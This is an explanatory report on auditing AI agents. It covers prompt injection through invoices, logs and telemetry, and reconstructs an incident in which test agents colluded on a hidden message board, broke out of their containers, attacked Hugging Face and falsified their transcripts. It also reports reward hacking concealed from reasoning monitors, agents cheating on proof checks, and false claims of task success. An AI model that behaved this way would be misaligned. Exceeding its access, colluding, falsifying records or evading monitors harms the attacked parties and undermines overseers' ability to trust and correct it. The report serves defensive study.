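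*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a possible explanation for this. Part of a model's reward can depend only on its output, such as whether its code passes the tests, and part can depend only on its reasoning text. If the tests still reward a hack but a penalty discourages writing about it, the model can score best by continuing to hack without mentioning it. Google's comparison fits this explanation. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

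thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors, the programs that read reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He adds that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant test didn't yet exist.

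An audit record should include the model's version alongside its reasoning. If a firm upgrades its agent and suspicious passages in the reasoning become rarer, the new model may be safer, or it may only be revealing less. The firm can check by comparing how often each version took improper actions.

### When nothing happens

If the agent reads the invoice and sends nothing to the attacker, it may have recognised the line of white text as an attack, or read it and disregarded it. Or the harness may have cut the PDF off before the line reached the model. The action log is the same in all three cases, but if the model never received the line, the firm has learned nothing about how well the agent resists attacks.

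Researchers can make the same mistake. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rechecked an earlier result in which 62.8% of attacks on the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded. With corrected test software, the figure fell to zero. The earlier result was wrong largely because some of the attack text never reached the agent and the scoring method was flawed. The corrected test also recorded whether the agent encountered the planted text, which it did in 41 of 43 attacks. Without that count, a score of zero could have meant that the attacks weren't reaching the agent.

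Whether a stopped action appears in the log also depends on what stopped it. The Flight Recorder creates an event when it intercepts a tool call. If the agent proposes the payroll email and a mail rule blocks it, the log contains the proposed call and a verdict of "deny". If the model rejects the white line during its reasoning and never proposes the email, the recorder has nothing to log. A firm that doesn't record reasoning therefore loses its evidence of these early refusals, which are the agent's most successful ones.

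One remedy is to give the agent a tool for reporting suspicious content. When the agent refuses, it calls the tool, and the harness can log that call with the identifier of the text that prompted the refusal. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents a channel like this. The agents were told to solve 71 mathematical problems without cheating. They solved 37 in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and news of it spread through a shared library.

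Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the flaw. Nine exploited it, and another five resisted at first but gave in. The other 24 declined to use it, and some reported the cheating. The incident wasn't a prompt injection, and the article doesn't give the number of agents that reported. But it still shows why a firm can't treat an empty reporting channel as proof that nothing happened, since an agent may miss an attack, or notice it and stay silent.

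The reporting tool should record a choice from a short list, such as "ignored" or "asked the user", as well as an explanation. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. The measured rate of mismatch differed about tenfold depending on whether the decision was taken from an explicit tag or by a simple program that used the last matching phrase in the reasoning. An investigator who extracted refusals from free text could make errors of a similar size.

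### Whether agents tell the user

An agent's final answer is an unreliable warning of an attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) studied injections that succeed without leaving any visible sign in that answer. Whether an injection stays hidden depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after obeying the attacker. If it does, the clerk in the invoice case gets a normal message that the invoices are in the ledger. The researchers built an attack that uses text in a single tool result to make the agent return to the task, and it had the highest rate of hidden successes on all four models they tested. They studied only single requests, so a user might still discover the attack in a longer conversation.

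*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* also measured disclosure, but only one attack on the most capable models succeeded. The agent sent out the data and reported only that it had completed the user's task. One case is very little evidence of how often agents disclose successful attacks. Even an agent that disclosed 95% of them would have a one-in-twenty chance of concealing the only one in a test. The paper sensibly recommends judging a defence partly by whether it tells the operator about the attacks it blocks.

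A developer can instruct its model to warn users about suspicious text, but that instruction is not evidence that a particular user received a warning, so the harness has to record the actual warning message.

### A record of a withheld action

Pustozerova and colleagues note that investigators can also learn from near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In the invoice case, a refusal is the firm's first sign that someone controls the supplier's email account. The firm could warn the supplier, and look for other messages from the same account. For that, it would need a record roughly like this:

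| Item | What the harness records | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The text that prompted the refusal, its source and the tool call that fetched it | The extracted text of the PDF, from the supplier's address |
| Proposed action | The tool and its arguments, or a note that the model proposed no call | An email with the payroll files, if the agent got that far |
| What stopped it | The model, an automatic rule with its version, or a person | The rule for outgoing mail |
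| Reason | The rule's verdict, and the model's explanation marked as its own account | "Deny"; "the document contains an instruction unrelated to the task" |
| Notification | The recipient, the exact message, and when it was sent and opened | A warning to the clerk at 10:02, which she opened at 10:38 |
| Decision | Who decided, what and when, or an entry that nobody answered | The clerk tells the agent to stop at 10:40 |
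| Next steps | What the agent did while it waited and afterwards | It entered the invoice at 10:05 |

The times can change the meaning of the record. Suppose no rule had blocked the email, and the agent had sent it at 10:05 without waiting for an answer. Someone reading a log with only the clerk's decision would think she had stopped the attack, when she had answered 35 minutes too late.

Approval settings matter for a similar reason. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both how much autonomy an agent's design allows and how much it had during the incident. The firm's policy may require approval for every outgoing email, but if the clerk had switched on automatic approval, the agent would have had no reason to ask her.

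An agent may encounter the same attack many times, and a clerk who gets 50 identical warnings will probably stop reading them. The harness can group warnings by the fingerprint of the suspicious text and send one warning with a count. An attacker can defeat this by changing a character in each copy, so the harness should also group warnings by sender or website. It still has to keep a separate record of every encounter, because the agent may refuse 49 times and comply once.

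### Which claims the reasoning can support

If the harness saved the reasoning unaltered, the text alone can establish some things about the model, but an investigator needs other records as well to establish most claims about the attack.

| Claim | What the reasoning text can show | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model suspected an attack | Enough, if the model wrote this before it acted | Nothing for this claim |
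| The model considered a rule and broke it anyway | That it considered the rule | The tool call that broke it |
| The model never noticed the white line | Very little, since models often fail to mention what influenced them | The full context, to check that the line was there; even then the claim may remain uncertain |
| The white line caused the email | A possible explanation | Lineage, and a test without the line |
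| The agent withheld the email | Only an intention | Tool calls and the mail server's log |
| The clerk approved the email | Only that the model wrote that she did | The request she saw and her signed answer |
| The agent finished the task | Only that the model believed or wrote this | The ledger itself |

An investigator may find no plan to deceive behind an agent's false claim of success. In *Why do models task game*, models that misreported their work often had no such plan, so reading their reasoning wasn't enough to explain what had happened. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, used rough calculations in its reasoning to convince itself that it might have succeeded.

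The best way to test whether the white line caused the email is to change the input and see whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such experiments to check explanations of models' behaviour, and reports cases where the reasoning omitted important parts of a decision. In the invoice case, the investigator could load Monday's saved context into an isolated copy of the system, where the agent can't send real email, and run the same model version 20 times with the white line and 20 times without it. If the agent tried to send the payroll files in 14 runs with the line and none without it, the line clearly made the email more likely.

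A negative result would be less conclusive. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing in all 20 runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so the investigator might need hundreds of runs to rule it out. The test also requires the complete context, the model's settings and a provider that still offers that version of the model. A firm that waits months to investigate may have all the records it needs but no longer be able to run the model.

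## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: reconstructing events from flawed records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents left far more evidence than most deployments keep, including their reasoning. Investigators still had to estimate when events happened and work around gaps in the records, and OpenAI chose most of what they read.

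The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a practice target through a specified software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, and intended each agent to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, there are 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

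The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

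The agents found a way onto the internet, collected Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed there, and on 11 July began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Many of the agents already knew how to compute their flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they hoped to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

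### Messages that recruited other agents

The agents' messages to each other worked like adversarial inputs, although no outsider planted them. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw. Once an agent reached the board, it also received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks it may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels.

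METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them took part. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and then it rose within hours. METR also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment or a share of divided work, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Most of them were probably acting on a goal they shared with the board's writers rather than simply obeying an order.

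To test whether the messages caused agents to join, an investigator could run the model from the same starting point with and without the messages, as in the invoice case. METR couldn't do that with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The evidence that the messages had this effect therefore consists of the timing and what the agents wrote.

At least one agent declined to join the attack after noticing that another agent was probably behind a Hugging Face account with malicious datasets. It described this in its reasoning as malicious activity, and METR could recognise the refusal only from that reasoning. METR doesn't say how many agents refused. Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, but some of those may have been busy with other work, so the number of refusals could be anywhere from one to several dozen.

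Other agents set narrower limits. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset through a hacked account. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Both were using a computer that other agents had broken into.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. Hugging Face had already concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but didn't know which model the system used. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline, and an animated replay from Hugging Face puts the total at 17,613 recovered actions.

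Much of this evidence came from logs on a code sandbox that the attacking agents had taken over as a base. The sandbox belonged to a cloud company's customer. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it rebuilt the agents' actions from these logs. *Dead drops in public*, a security firm's article in SC Media, adds that Hugging Face also used its own logs. Hugging Face was lucky, since an attacker more concerned about human investigators might have wiped the sandbox.

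The recovered logs contained commands, and METR later had the agents' reasoning as well. Hugging Face believed that "the agent" wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found instead that about 60% of the agents it labelled mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. An agent searching private datasets would probably run similar commands for either purpose. METR's explanation seems more likely, because many of the agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. But METR admits that the two motives were hard to separate and that it didn't check the labels in detail.

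The two companies identified the source of the intrusion by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an online account that its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. Neither company needed tamper-evident logs to make this identification, because each had found the same details independently.

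Some evidence never passed through either company. The security firm writing in SC Media had automatically copied 510 files from two public repositories where the agents stored their work. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which independent researchers published in September, relies entirely on public traces and reports that agents tried to remove signs of their work. METR's scans had found little reasoning about hiding from humans, though METR said the scans could have missed stronger cases.

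### What OpenAI let the investigators see

At first, OpenAI told the public little about the intrusion. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's short list with Hugging Face's 23 pages. METR's agreement with OpenAI, reached the same day, gave three outsiders access to transcripts with unedited reasoning. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems but could ask for more data.

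The first transcripts were a poor sample. OpenAI supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the names of Hugging Face's systems. METR searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 of the board's messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. In a larger test with about 300 messages, OpenAI could trace only a quarter. METR warned in its draft that it might be missing important events.

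OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set was every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. The larger set changed the findings, as METR learned only during this last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. Its report would have omitted this if the investigation had ended a week earlier.

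OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents used during training in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. As a result, nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important removals that the report didn't disclose, and it stated that there were none. This protects readers against misleading omissions if they trust METR's judgement of what is important, but it doesn't let them check the evidence. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100. METR paraphrased others, and in places it wasn't sure what the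 original text meant.

METR says it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

### Reconstructed times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these in the time available, so METR estimated them. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that printed the date or received a dated reply from a website. (Often this was possible only because they had internet access that OpenAI hadn't intended.) METR used these moments as fixed points and spread the messages between them evenly. If an agent saw time t₀ at message n₀ and time t₁ at message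 n₁, the estimated time of message n is

t = t₀ + (t₁ − t₀) × (n − n₀) / (n₁ − n₀).

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at message 200 and 10:30 at message 260. The formula puts message 220 at 10:10. But if the agent spent the first 25 minutes waiting for a download, the true time was about 10:27.

METR tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from the known times around it. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the test provides little evidence about long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes.

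The main events also match the times in OpenAI's report (all in UTC):

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal its files | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent runs commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

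METR took some technical details from the companies' own timelines, which weakens this agreement as evidence. The security firm in SC Media provides a better check because it recorded upload times on its own system. The last file it received arrived at 01:38 on 12 July. METR had estimated that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 that night. METR doesn't know why they stopped, and OpenAI's table of key events doesn't list the stoppage.

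The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show how the attack developed from hour to hour, but they can't always establish which agent did something first. METR's software placed one case of falsification before the message board existed. METR thinks the transcript was out of order, the time was wrong, or the software had misread the event. When one agent replied to another, the text shows which message came first, even if the recorded times are wrong.

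Even an exact timestamp doesn't show an action's purpose. OpenAI's table dates the first message on the rebuilt Artifactory server to 16:01 on 8 July. METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00, and says the agent behind it had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create directories there. OpenAI's entry may well be one of that agent's early experiments. The server would have recorded a new directory whether the agent was experimenting or sending a message, and only the agent's reasoning could show when it began using directory names to ask other agents for help.

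### Missing activity

Most transcripts are incomplete. Sometimes an agent's container, the isolated environment in which its commands ran, reset to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of the transcript. Other transcripts end too early. One agent later found messages on the board that it had written before a reset, which had also erased its memory of them.

METR measured the gaps in its transcripts by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching for the action that posted each one. It found the action for 93 messages, and only the likely author for nearly all the others. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the share of activity covered could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

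Gaps of this size hardly affect the large numbers. Even if 7% of the activity is missing, it's clear that hundreds of agents took part. The gaps matter more for rare events, such as a refusal or an attempt to warn someone, because one missing segment could contain the only example. Because the method starts from messages on the board, it also can't measure what agents told each other elsewhere. METR found that some agents shared files through outside services, though its scans suggested that this was a small part of the total.

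Agents could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By OpenAI's own account, they had gained administrator access to Artifactory, the server that held the board, on 13 July. METR considers it unlikely that they changed anything important, because the attempts it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to alter old messages, but it can't rule it out.

Tracing messages from the board back to the transcripts can't reveal a deletion, since a deleted message would never enter the sample. Investigators would need to look for messages that appear in a transcript but not on the board. METR built a list of messages from the transcripts for another purpose, and it had about 110,000 entries, many more than the board. METR thinks most of the extra entries are messages that agents tried and failed to post, which makes the list a poor test for deletions.

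### AI models as readers of the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an average of only a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which sorted the transcripts, looked for particular behaviours and picked out passages for the investigators. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

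METR found that one analysis agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also found that a search for falsified transcripts had missed the agent that founded the message board. Results depended heavily on the wording of the question. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, and about 50% did under looser ones.

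The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the submission. Errors like this all make the attackers look better, so reading more transcripts won't average them out.

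METR was also using one of the models under investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no case of the model misleading it, but says it can't rule this out. It would have been useful to check a sample of the transcripts with a second model from another developer, which would make some of the same mistakes but have less reason to protect OpenAI's agents.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would normally take days. METR hit similar filters at first and needed OpenAI to switch them off. Without that cooperation,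 an investigator would have had to switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did.

How much an AI reader's errors matter depends on the claim. METR's search for agents that thought about alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. Even if the search missed 90% of real cases, the true number would be 30 to 60, or at most about 5% of the transcripts. It's therefore safe to say that few agents considered alerting a human, but much less safe to say that none alerted one, because a single missed transcript could disprove that.

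### False entries in the transcripts

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious tests, and it saw no successful edits to the source transcripts. It said it might have missed more skilful falsification.

METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, and describes these as the real transcripts, not the copies that agents could edit. OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

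The two statements can both be true if OpenAI meant that nobody altered its logs after they were written, because some entries were already false when the harness saved them. They can also both be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one METR read. OpenAI's report doesn't mention either explanation. On an ordinary reading the statements conflict, and METR's is better supported because it gives a count and describes specific cases. OpenAI commented on METR's drafts before both reports came out on the same day, so it had the chance to explain the difference.

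This matters little for METR's main conclusions, because the attack left traces at Hugging Face and in public repositories, and the false entries that METR found were trials. But someone who has only a transcript can no longer assume that every result in it is genuine.

### Who raised the alarm

None of the agents that considered alerting a human did so. Some decided it wasn't their job. Others saw no way to do it, and one noted that it had no user to tell. One agent found a private key exposed in a log and called for urgent containment, but it addressed the warning to the message board. A reporting tool might have helped in some of these cases, but not with the hundreds of agents that never considered a warning.

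OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, eight days after the breach, so the page would have come about nine days earlier. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it in hindsight, using a system it had expanded because of this incident, and METR didn't check it. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters for a system that monitors tens of thousands of agents.

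OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

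The public record is thinnest on why the responders in June decided that the run could continue, although it does include an agent's reasoning from the moment the agent found the board. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals. Its new rules require staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If OpenAI had rated the June alert as serious, that rule might have stopped the run.

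### What tamper-evident records would have settled

Some of the doubts about this incident come from poor record-keeping, and signed, hash-chained and timestamped records would have removed them. Critics have argued that this is true of the doubts in general.

| Doubt | Would such records settle it? |
|---|---|
| When did each agent act? | Yes, if the agents couldn't reach the clock |
| Did anyone change a transcript afterwards? | Yes, if an outsider held an earlier fingerprint |
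| What happened in the missing segments? | They would reveal each gap, but recovering the text takes a copy stored elsewhere |
| Were some entries false from the start? | Only if the software that signs them observed the action itself |
| Did METR get every relevant transcript? | Only with a signed list of all the runs |
| Did agents communicate through other channels? | No |
| Did the AI readers misunderstand the transcripts? | No |
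| Why did staff let the June run continue? | No, unless someone recorded the reasons |

The critics are right that each entry should have had a timestamp, because METR spent part of its six days estimating the missing times. The critics are also right that METR shouldn't have had to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. If OpenAI had given an outside party a fingerprint of each transcript in July, METR could have checked this itself in August.

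False entries are harder to deal with, because signing software signs a result whether or not it is true. To detect them, the software would have had to observe what was actually executed from a separate machine, because several of these agents broke out of their containers.

A chain for each transcript also wouldn't show whether OpenAI had handed over all the transcripts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR read about 1,300 transcripts. With a signed list of every run, METR could have drawn its own random sample and checked how many relevant agents OpenAI's search had missed. A company could produce such a list without revealing any transcript's contents.

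The message board would probably have had no protection. It consisted of directory names in a store for software packages, which OpenAI hadn't set up as a communication system. A firm that carefully signed its agents' transcripts might never think to sign the directory names. Yet METR relied on the board to find out which transcripts were missing.

On 13 July, one of the agents accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Within hours, agents began signing important messages, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR was also unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent, and it settled the question by tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. A valid signature could show that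 an order to continue the attack came from the usual coordinator, but the coordinator had no authority to give that order.

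## Attack text stored in logs: the experiments on AI operations agents

Hugging Face and METR had AI models read most of their evidence, and security teams increasingly use models to sort everyday alerts. This makes it riskier to follow the advice to store everything an agent reads, because an exact copy of an adversarial input can still work as an attack, and the next model to read it may have more access than the first.

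Suppose the office agent ignores the white line in the invoice, which asks it to forward the payroll folder, and the firm logs the full text. A second agent, which checks the log for signs of trouble, then reads the same request. Because this agent can open files and send email, logging the full text gives the attack another chance to succeed.

The security company Tenet demonstrated a similar attack in August 2026, according to Churchill's *The firewall blocked the attack* (2026). A firewall blocked a malicious web request and copied it into the log byte for byte. An AI agent that read the log treated the text as an instruction and changed the records that direct a company's web and email traffic. One leading coding agent followed the instruction in nine of ten attempts.

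### How outsiders steered repair agents

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments. AIOps, short for "AI for IT operations", uses agents to find the cause of a fault in a company's computer systems and propose or carry out a repair. The agents rely on telemetry, meaning logs, performance measurements and records of how requests moved through the system.

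An outsider can't edit telemetry but can add entries to it by sending requests that fail. Websites often log part of a failed request, such as a username or the address of a missing page. The researchers' software sent faulty requests to the public parts of an application and put its own text in those fields. The text gave a false but plausible cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair. The errors also triggered the alert that started the agent, because there were more than 100 web errors within a minute.

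Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs: installing software from an attacker's source, returning to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. An attack counted as successful if the agent's repair matched the attacker's, whether or not the agent carried it out. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked.

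| Runs | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| GPT-4o, all applications | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, all applications | 84% |
| All 180 runs | 90% |

The attack worked because the text looked like a diagnosis. Attacks that recommended a harmful repair using ten standard injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, all failed, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of the runs. Two automatic detectors, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and one from Meta, missed every text disguised as a diagnosis, and a third caught 15%.

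The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent added the exact version of the company's web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied. An engineer asked to approve the repair would have seen accurate internal details next to the attacker's explanation.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and some newer ones resist these attacks much better. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026; not the Shah who co-authored the Google audit design) tested eight models on cloud logs with planted commands. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 160. But Sonnet ran other dangerous commands in 31 of those runs and in none of 50 runs with harmless logs, so the planted text probably still influenced it.

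The problem also affects real companies. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Tenet sent fake error reports to Sentry, a service that collects software errors, and AI coding assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

### Misleading a reader that cannot act

Planted text can distort an agent's reports even when the agent has no tools. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested the small model GPT-4o-mini as a security analyst that could only write text. They added misleading text to 120 malicious log entries in each test.

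When the log contained a forged note from a security administrator, the model labelled 68% of the attacks harmless. When it contained text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict, 96% of the model's summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. These summaries rarely labelled an entry benign outright, so software that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all of these successful attacks.

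Restricting the model to a few prewritten answers reduced the 96% to 38%. The strongest defence reduced the average success rate across all kinds of attack and task from 26.6% to 11.8%. These figures come from one old model and artificial logs, so they are weak evidence of the rates for current models. They show that an AI that can only read and summarise logs can still cause harm, because a security team may ignore a real attack after reading the AI's summary.

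### Why escaping characters is not enough

Attackers manipulated logs long before AI models read them. In ordinary log injection, an attacker submits a username that contains a line break, followed by text that looks like a separate entry, such as a successful login by the administrator. If the software writes the username to the log unchanged, a reader sees two entries. An attacker can also include web markup, so that a browser-based log viewer shows a false link or runs a script.

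Escaping solves both problems by replacing the line break with the two visible characters \n, and the bracket that opens a web tag with a code that the browser displays as an ordinary bracket. This works because log formats and browsers give special meaning to a limited, known set of characters. Once the software has escaped them, the attacker's text stays inside its field.

A language model has no such set of characters. A sentence that blames an outdated server and recommends a download needs no line breaks or markup, so escaping leaves it unchanged. David C of the NCSC makes a similar comparison with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can send a database its commands and a user's data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command, but a model receives instructions and data together as one text.

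Encoding can still weaken the attack. In the hotel application, the planted text could appear only inside web addresses, where encoding replaced spaces and punctuation with codes. The agents ignored this text more often, but the attack succeeded in 82% of runs.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let an outsider plant text in a log entry and make the assistant's summary include a phishing link. The user had to open an extra panel to see the planted text. Google stopped the summaries from showing clickable links, which protects the person reading them, but that change alone doesn't stop the model from following planted text or repeating it in words.

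### Replacing outsiders' text before a model reads it

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from the agent's view of the log. It works in three steps:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the software sends requests containing a unique marker to the application and finds every telemetry field in which the marker appears.
2. It builds a template for each kind of entry, identifying the fields that an outsider can fill.
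3. When the agent requests telemetry, the software replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as "User#12".

The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that 50 errors involved one username. The three applications needed 228 templates in total. With the defence on, none of the attacks succeeded.

The defence depends on finding in advance all the fields that can contain an attacker's text. If a software update adds a new error message that includes the username, the attacker's text gets through until someone adds a template. Entries without a regular structure may not fit any template, and the defence doesn't cover text from other sources, such as a malicious tool. The researchers used a model to write some of the templates and recommend that a person check them.

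The agent solved 18 of 36 ordinary repair tasks without the defence and 17 with it. But these tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and a user's text is unlikely to matter much for either. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the application, the placeholder would hide the cause.

### Handling the doctored invoice

In the invoice case, the outsider's text is the evidence, so the firm has to keep it unaltered. It can do this safely by storing the original separately from the copies and descriptions that people and models use every day.

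| Place | What it holds | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted store | The original PDF and the exact text that the agent received, both encrypted | A few named investigators |
| Searchable log | Fingerprints of both, their length, source and time, and a category such as "hidden request to send files" | Security staff |
| Investigator's screen | The text as plain characters, with inactive links and visible codes for hidden characters | An investigator who opens the item |
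| AI reader's view | The log entry, with "InvoiceText#7" in place of the text | An agent that can't open files or send email |

The firm needs both the PDF and the extracted text, because the agent read the text but only the PDF shows that the line was white. It must compute fingerprints before it escapes or cleans anything, or they won't match the originals. For sensitive identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest fingerprints that depend on a secret key. The same method would suit short fields such as usernames, because anyone could test guesses against an ordinary fingerprint.

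File names, subject lines and senders' display names need the same treatment, because an outsider chooses them too. Copilot's audit log leaves out the text of the invoice but includes its file name, which could contain an instruction. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, recommend separating the fields that a cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies. Before a model saw the client's fields, software would shorten them, escape them and mark them as data. It would use only the fingerprints of those fields to match related events. Manivannan and Alharthi haven't built this part of their system.

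A model can suggest the category for the searchable log. It should have no tools, and it should choose from a fixed list because a free description might quote the attack and put it back in the log. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that the model can still choose the wrong category, so an investigator should treat the category as a lead and read the original in any serious case.

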